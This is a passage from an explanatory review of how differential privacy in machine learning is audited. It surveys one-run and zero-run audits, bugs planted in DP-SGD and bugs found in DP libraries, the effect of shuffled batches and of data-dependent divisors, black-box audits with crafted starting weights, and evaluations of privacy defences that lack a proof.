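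A one-run audit can approach the true epsilon only if the number of canaries that leak nearly the full amount grows without limit and the auditor can detect each one without knowing which others were included. For DP-SGD the main obstacle is interference, as in the last example, because each update sums many gradients. Giving each canary its own coordinate removes the interference but limits the number of canaries. Keinan and colleagues simulated DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates and an epsilon of 2, and found that some crowding improves the audit. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight. They also proposed telling the auditor the right answer after each guess to help with later guesses, and proved that the resulting bound remains valid.

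### Using the shape of the noise again

Later one-run methods recover much of the loss by using the trade-off curve again. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) account for the fact that an auditor's most confident guesses should be unusually accurate. They calculate how accurate the best r of n guesses could be under a given curve, and reject the curve if the actual guesses do better. With enough canaries, this closes the gap completely for plain Gaussian noise, where each canary has its own coordinate and nothing interferes with it. On DP-SGD, their bounds were higher than those of two earlier one-run methods at every privacy level they tried.

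Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, don't convert the scores into guesses at all. They add up each canary's dot products over the whole run. A sum of many small random contributions is approximately normal, so the scores of included and excluded canaries form two bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the mean and spread of each curve, with a margin for error, and report the smallest epsilon within that margin. On CIFAR-10 with a proved epsilon of 8, this gave about 6.7 from one run, against about 4.7 and 3.3 for two earlier one-run methods. There is no threshold to choose, so the bias that Dorseuil and colleagues found in threshold selection does not arise. But the result depends on the Gaussian shape, as it did in 2023. (Agrawal and colleagues say that the 2023 method needs thousands of training runs, which is a mistake.)

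### Auditing a model that already exists

All these methods need control over the training data, which outsiders rarely have. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) audits a released model using examples known to be in its training data and others known not to be. For a language model, these could be Wikipedia pages from before and after its training date.

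But the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the model. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, anyone can separate them by vocabulary. An uncorrected audit would then indicate a leak even in an algorithm that ignores its data. Cebere and colleagues train a separate classifier to estimate, from an example's content alone, the probability that it is a member. They then randomly discard some correct guesses, more often those that were easy to make without the model. A correct guess always counts when the classifier's estimate is 50%, but only about once in 99 times when the estimate is 99%.

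They tested this on GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, trained further on Wikipedia text without privacy protection. They used text from a similar model as the non-members. The most cautious lower bound on μ rose from 0.17 after 37 passes through the data to 0.67 after 150, equivalent to an epsilon of about 2.8 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Without the correction, the last figure would have been 1.86.

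The correction accounts only for the differences between the groups that the classifier finds, and nobody can prove that it has found them all. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the classifier so that others can try to build a better one. They also prove that the audit is impossible when the groups do not overlap. In their example of severe separation, the members are Enron emails from a public training set for language models, and the non-members are a collection of spam. Their classifiers separated the two almost perfectly without querying any language model, and the corrected lower bound was zero.

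## What have the audits revealed about private training?

Nasr and colleagues designed their two-run audit partly as a debugging tool. To test it, they planted three bugs in DP-SGD code that trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a claimed epsilon of 1.27. They audited single training steps, with the canary gradient in every batch, and compared their Gaussian formula with three older methods. Two of these used the old formula, one with Clopper-Pearson intervals and the other with Bayesian intervals. The third, published by Lu and colleagues in 2022, puts a confidence interval directly on the ratio in that formula.

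### Three planted bugs

The first bug clipped the gradients after averaging them, which is similar to the mistake in the backpropagation clipping code. All four methods detected it. The older ones gave lower bounds on epsilon below 10, while the Gaussian formula gave more than 35. Nasr and colleagues argue that only the higher bound shows that the code is completely broken. The difference matters less than they suggest, because an epsilon of 10 already lets one probability be 22,000 times another, and the higher bound depends on the assumed Gaussian shape.

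The second bug was in the noise. Software generates random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise. The faulty code chose among only 100 seeds, so an attacker who knew the 100 possible noise vectors could subtract each in turn. The Gaussian formula and Lu and colleagues' method detected this bug, but the old formula missed it with both kinds of interval. A similar error had occurred in real software, when the standard DP-SGD example for JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, reused a seed to add noise to different groups of parameters. If two groups receive the same noise, subtracting one from the other cancels it.

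The third bug added slightly too little noise. This can happen when several machines share the work and each adds noise to its own average before the program combines them. The Gaussian formula detected the violation when the true epsilon was 1.57 and the noise was about a fifth too low. The older methods still missed it when epsilon was 2.17 and the noise was about 40% too low. This is the best evidence for the new formula, because a loose audit can find only large errors.

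Errors in how the code draws its batches would probably still escape this kind of audit.

### Shuffled batches

The usual privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that each batch includes each example independently, with the same small probability. Sampling this way is slow on large datasets and produces batches of varying size, which modern hardware handles poorly. Many programmers therefore shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, but still report the epsilon for independent sampling. Nobody has yet proved a tight bound for shuffling.

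Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2026), measured how wrong the reported figures can be. They began with a simplified algorithm that has no neural network and publishes a noisy sum for each batch of records. Each record is a number between −1 and 1. The target is +1 and all the others are −1. In the neighbouring dataset, a zero replaces the target. The attacker knows that the target is in exactly one batch per pass through the data, but not which one. The attacker therefore compares how probable the published sums are under each dataset, averaging over the batches that could contain the target. With 100 batches, one pass and σ = 1, independent sampling would give an epsilon of at most 0.73. The audit of the shuffled version certified 4.01, using a billion simulated runs.

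They then ran the simplified algorithm with 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. In about two-thirds of the cases, the lower bound was well above the epsilon for independent sampling. The largest gap came from the settings of a language model fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, where the reported epsilon was 3 and the lower bound was 12.7. With the settings of one CIFAR-10 classifier, the lower bound was 6.39, barely above the reported 6.24. Annamalai and colleagues present the 12.7 as an audit of the published language model, but they never attacked that model, and the figure is a lower bound on what the simplified algorithm leaks with the same settings.

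Their attacks on DP-SGD itself gave smaller violations. For a small network trained on 10,000 pictures of clothing in batches of 100, the lower bound on epsilon was 3.46 when the claimed value was 1, and 5.78 when it was 4. With batches of 1,000, they found only small violations, and only in some settings. These attackers could insert the canary gradient and also an opposing gradient in every batch that didn't contain the target, which made the target's batch easier to spot. When attackers could insert only the canary gradient, the lower bound never exceeded the claimed epsilon. Shuffling therefore breaks the guarantee as stated, since differential privacy must hold against the strongest attacker, but the experiments don't show that it helps a weaker one.

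Some programs don't shuffle properly. They shuffle only within a small buffer, or form the batches first and then shuffle the batches. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues certified an epsilon of 0.29 for the first shortcut and 1.00 for the second. They found the second in 290 public code files, 2.6% of those they compared, though those projects train without privacy.

### Bugs inside the libraries

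The tool that Cebere and colleagues used to find 13 violations in DP libraries needs only two runs of a program and, in its basic form, no statistics. In the first run, on dataset D, it records the output of every routine that adds noise. In the second, on a neighbouring dataset D′, it makes each routine return the recorded output instead of drawing new noise. Everything outside the routines should be identical in both runs, and the inputs to each routine should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count, and declares a sensitivity of 1. Three records give 6 and four give 8, so the difference of 2 exceeds the declared sensitivity and reveals the error and its location.

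Many of the bugs were simple slips. SmartNoise SDK removed outliers from the data and then computed covariances from the original copy. Diffprivlib's linear regression needed the larger of a feature's two bounds to calculate the sensitivity, but the code used the lower bound twice. In Synthcity, one choice of settings reduced the noise to zero. In a blog post about the work, David Erb and Jack Fitzsimons, two of Cebere's coauthors, report that maintainers of several of the libraries have agreed to add the tests to their routine checks.

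The count of 13 is only a rough guide to how common such bugs are. Cebere and colleagues may have missed some, because they stopped at the first bug they detected in each implementation, and where they found none, the result covers only the pairs of datasets they tried. But one of the bugs they describe, in SmartNoise SQL, made the reported epsilon too large, which doesn't harm privacy.

Tramèr and his coauthors checked the DP-SGD implementations in two libraries. JAX Privacy passed, but Opacus, Meta's PyTorch library for private training, failed because it calculates the expected batch size from the number of examples in the dataset, which changes when one person joins. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

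### Dividing by the batch size

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size. Dividing by a fixed public number can't affect privacy, but Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the divisor often depends on the private data. In the original algorithm it is the expected batch size Nq, where N is the number of examples and q is the probability of sampling each one. Adding one example makes the divisor slightly larger, and so makes the noise in the final update slightly smaller. The effect is the same in every coordinate, so an attacker can estimate the spread of the noise from all the coordinates together and work out which dataset was used. The usual proof and the 2023 audit both treat the undivided sum as the output, so neither accounts for this leak.

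Wang and colleagues audited one training step of four published methods, including one from 2020 by Tramèr and Dan Boneh, on neighbouring datasets of four and five images. All four leaked more than the usual analysis allows, but such tiny datasets exaggerate the leakage. Adding a fifth image shrinks the noise by 20%, which an attacker can detect from a hundred coordinates. In a dataset of 59,999 images, one more shrinks the noise by only one part in 60,000, and an attacker with 1.5 million coordinates can measure its spread only to about one part in 1,700. By this rough calculation, the attacker would have to combine more than a thousand steps for the difference to be as large as the measurement error.

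Recent versions of Opacus round Nq down to a whole number. Most pairs of neighbouring datasets then have the same divisor, and Wang and colleagues confirm that the usual guarantee holds for these pairs. For the remaining pairs, rounding makes the leak worse. If q is 0.005, the divisor is 299 for 59,999 examples and 300 for 60,000, a change that the same 1.5 million coordinates would reveal in a single step. DP must hold for every pair, so the claimed guarantee fails. Programmers can fix this by choosing the divisor in advance, without looking at the data. The error is in how the software and some papers apply the proof, and clipping and adding noise still work as intended.

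### What the finished model reveals

Many real attackers see only the finished model. Nasr and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 models trained on data that included a canary image and 1,000 trained without it, at a proved epsilon of 8. The canary was a blank or mislabelled picture, and the attack used the probability that the model assigned to its label. The highest lower bound on epsilon was about 1.6, for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The other combinations of network and data gave much lower bounds, and random images with random labels gave none. Nasr and colleagues suggest that accuracy explains part of the difference. The Wide ResNet classified more than 70% of test images correctly, while the simpler convolutional network and the network for shopping records stayed below 50%.

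They also tested a conjecture that clipping gives some privacy even without noise. On the same Wide ResNet, the lower bound was 23.4 with a clipping limit of 0.1, 26.8 with a limit of 1, and 41.0 with a limit of 10, close to the maximum of 44 for 2,000 models. These numbers also depend on the assumed Gaussian shape. Still, the canary's losses barely overlapped between models trained with it and models trained without it, so clipping alone hardly protected it. The result also shows that this kind of attack can find a canary in a finished model, and that the noise was hiding it in the private models.

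### Weak attacks or a pessimistic proof?

There are two possible reasons why an audit certifies 1.6 when the proof allows 8. The attack might be too weak to extract everything the finished model leaks. Or the model might leak less than the proof allows, because the proof assumes that the attacker sees every update.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found a much stronger attack. The privacy proof holds for any starting weights, so they chose weights that favour the attacker. They first trained the network without privacy on similar data until ordinary examples produced only small gradients, which made the canary's gradient stand out in the private training that followed. At a proved epsilon of 10, the lower bound was 6.48 on 30,000 MNIST images and 4.96 on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.41 and 0.69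 for ordinary random starting weights. On samples of 1,000 images, the crafted weights gave 7.21 for MNIST and 6.95 for CIFAR-10.

These figures come from only 100 models with the canary and 100 without. The old formula could certify an epsilon of at most 3.3 from so few models, so the higher figures depend on the Gaussian formula. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also chose the threshold on the same models they used for the count, and they put the whole dataset in every batch, which removes the protection that random batches provide.

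An attacker might well control the starting weights in practice, because many private models start from a public model that someone else trained. Annamalai and De Cristofaro took a network trained on public images and privately retrained only its last layer. At a proved epsilon of 10, their audit gave a lower bound of 8.30 with crafted starting weights and 7.69 with ordinary ones. The proof therefore overstates the leak only slightly in this common setup, even without tampering.

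Using the whole dataset at every step helps an attacker who sees only the finished model, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the gradients don't depend on the current weights, so the finished model reflects only the sum of the noisy gradients. Over k steps, the canary contributes kC to this sum. The noise has standard deviation σC at each step, but it partly cancels, so its standard deviation in the sum is only √k · σC. The ratio is √k/σ, the same μ that composition gives for an attacker who sees every update, so hiding the updates doesn't weaken the attack in this case. With random batches, the canary takes part in only some of the steps, but the sum contains the noise from all of them, so an attacker who sees the updates separately has an advantage.

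Research on real networks supports this. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2025), Tudor Cebere, Aurélien Bellet and Nicolas Papernot studied attackers who plan a sequence of gradients in advance and see only the finished model. When a planned gradient entered every step, hiding the updates gave no extra privacy. When it entered only some steps, the audit matched the proof only for a specially constructed loss function and large batches, which suggests that a better proof is possible in other cases. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2025), by Nasr, Steinke and colleagues, estimates the leak before training by assuming the model is linear. Its estimates predicted audit results well, but the paper gives artificial examples that leak more than estimated, so the method can't replace a proof.

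For language models, the gap between the lower bounds from audits and the upper bounds from proofs is still wide. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) certified a lower bound on epsilon of about 1, compared with a proven upper bound of 4, even with canaries designed for auditing.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, describe existing audits of DP-SGD as nearly tight in a broad range of settings, with lower bounds within about 30% of the proved epsilon. The 2023 figures for canary gradients are that close, as are some for crafted starting weights, but ordinary training from random weights gave lower bounds of 0.69 for a proved epsilon of 10 and 1.6 for a proved epsilon of 8. A proof restricted to ordinary training might give a much smaller epsilon, but nobody has found such a proof.

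Modi and colleagues also showed that a change in training can easily defeat the audits. They added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each example during training and drops those that look most unusual. The score depends on the other examples only through the privately trained model, so two neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering and the proved epsilon stays the same. Accuracy hardly changed, but a range of audits of the finished model gave lower bounds of about zero. Modi and colleagues accept that either the filtered algorithm is more private than the proof can show, or the audits miss some leakage.

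The second explanation is somewhat plausible, because auditors choose unusual canaries and the filter removes unusual examples. A canary that never influences the model can't show how much the model leaks about examples that do. Modi and colleagues tried canaries designed to evade the filter, but the bounds still fell. They also looked for ordinary examples that the filter might have exposed, and found none that leaked as much as a canary does in unfiltered training.

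### Defences without a proof

Other defences have no proof, so measurements are the only evidence that they work. Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Tramèr examined five of them in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). Earlier evaluations mostly averaged the attack's success over many examples. A defence that exposed one person in a thousand and protected everyone else would do very well on such a test. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr instead used stronger attacks to measure the leakage of the most vulnerable examples, and found that the earlier evaluations had underestimated it by about a factor of ten.

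They also objected that designers of these defences rarely compare them with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD. They made that comparison themselves, adding so little noise in DP-SGD that the model remained accurate but the proved epsilon was too large to guarantee anything. DP-SGD still gave a better combination of accuracy and measured privacy than any of the five defences, probably because it clips every example's gradient to the same limit and adds noise at every step. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on guessing which examples an attacker will target.
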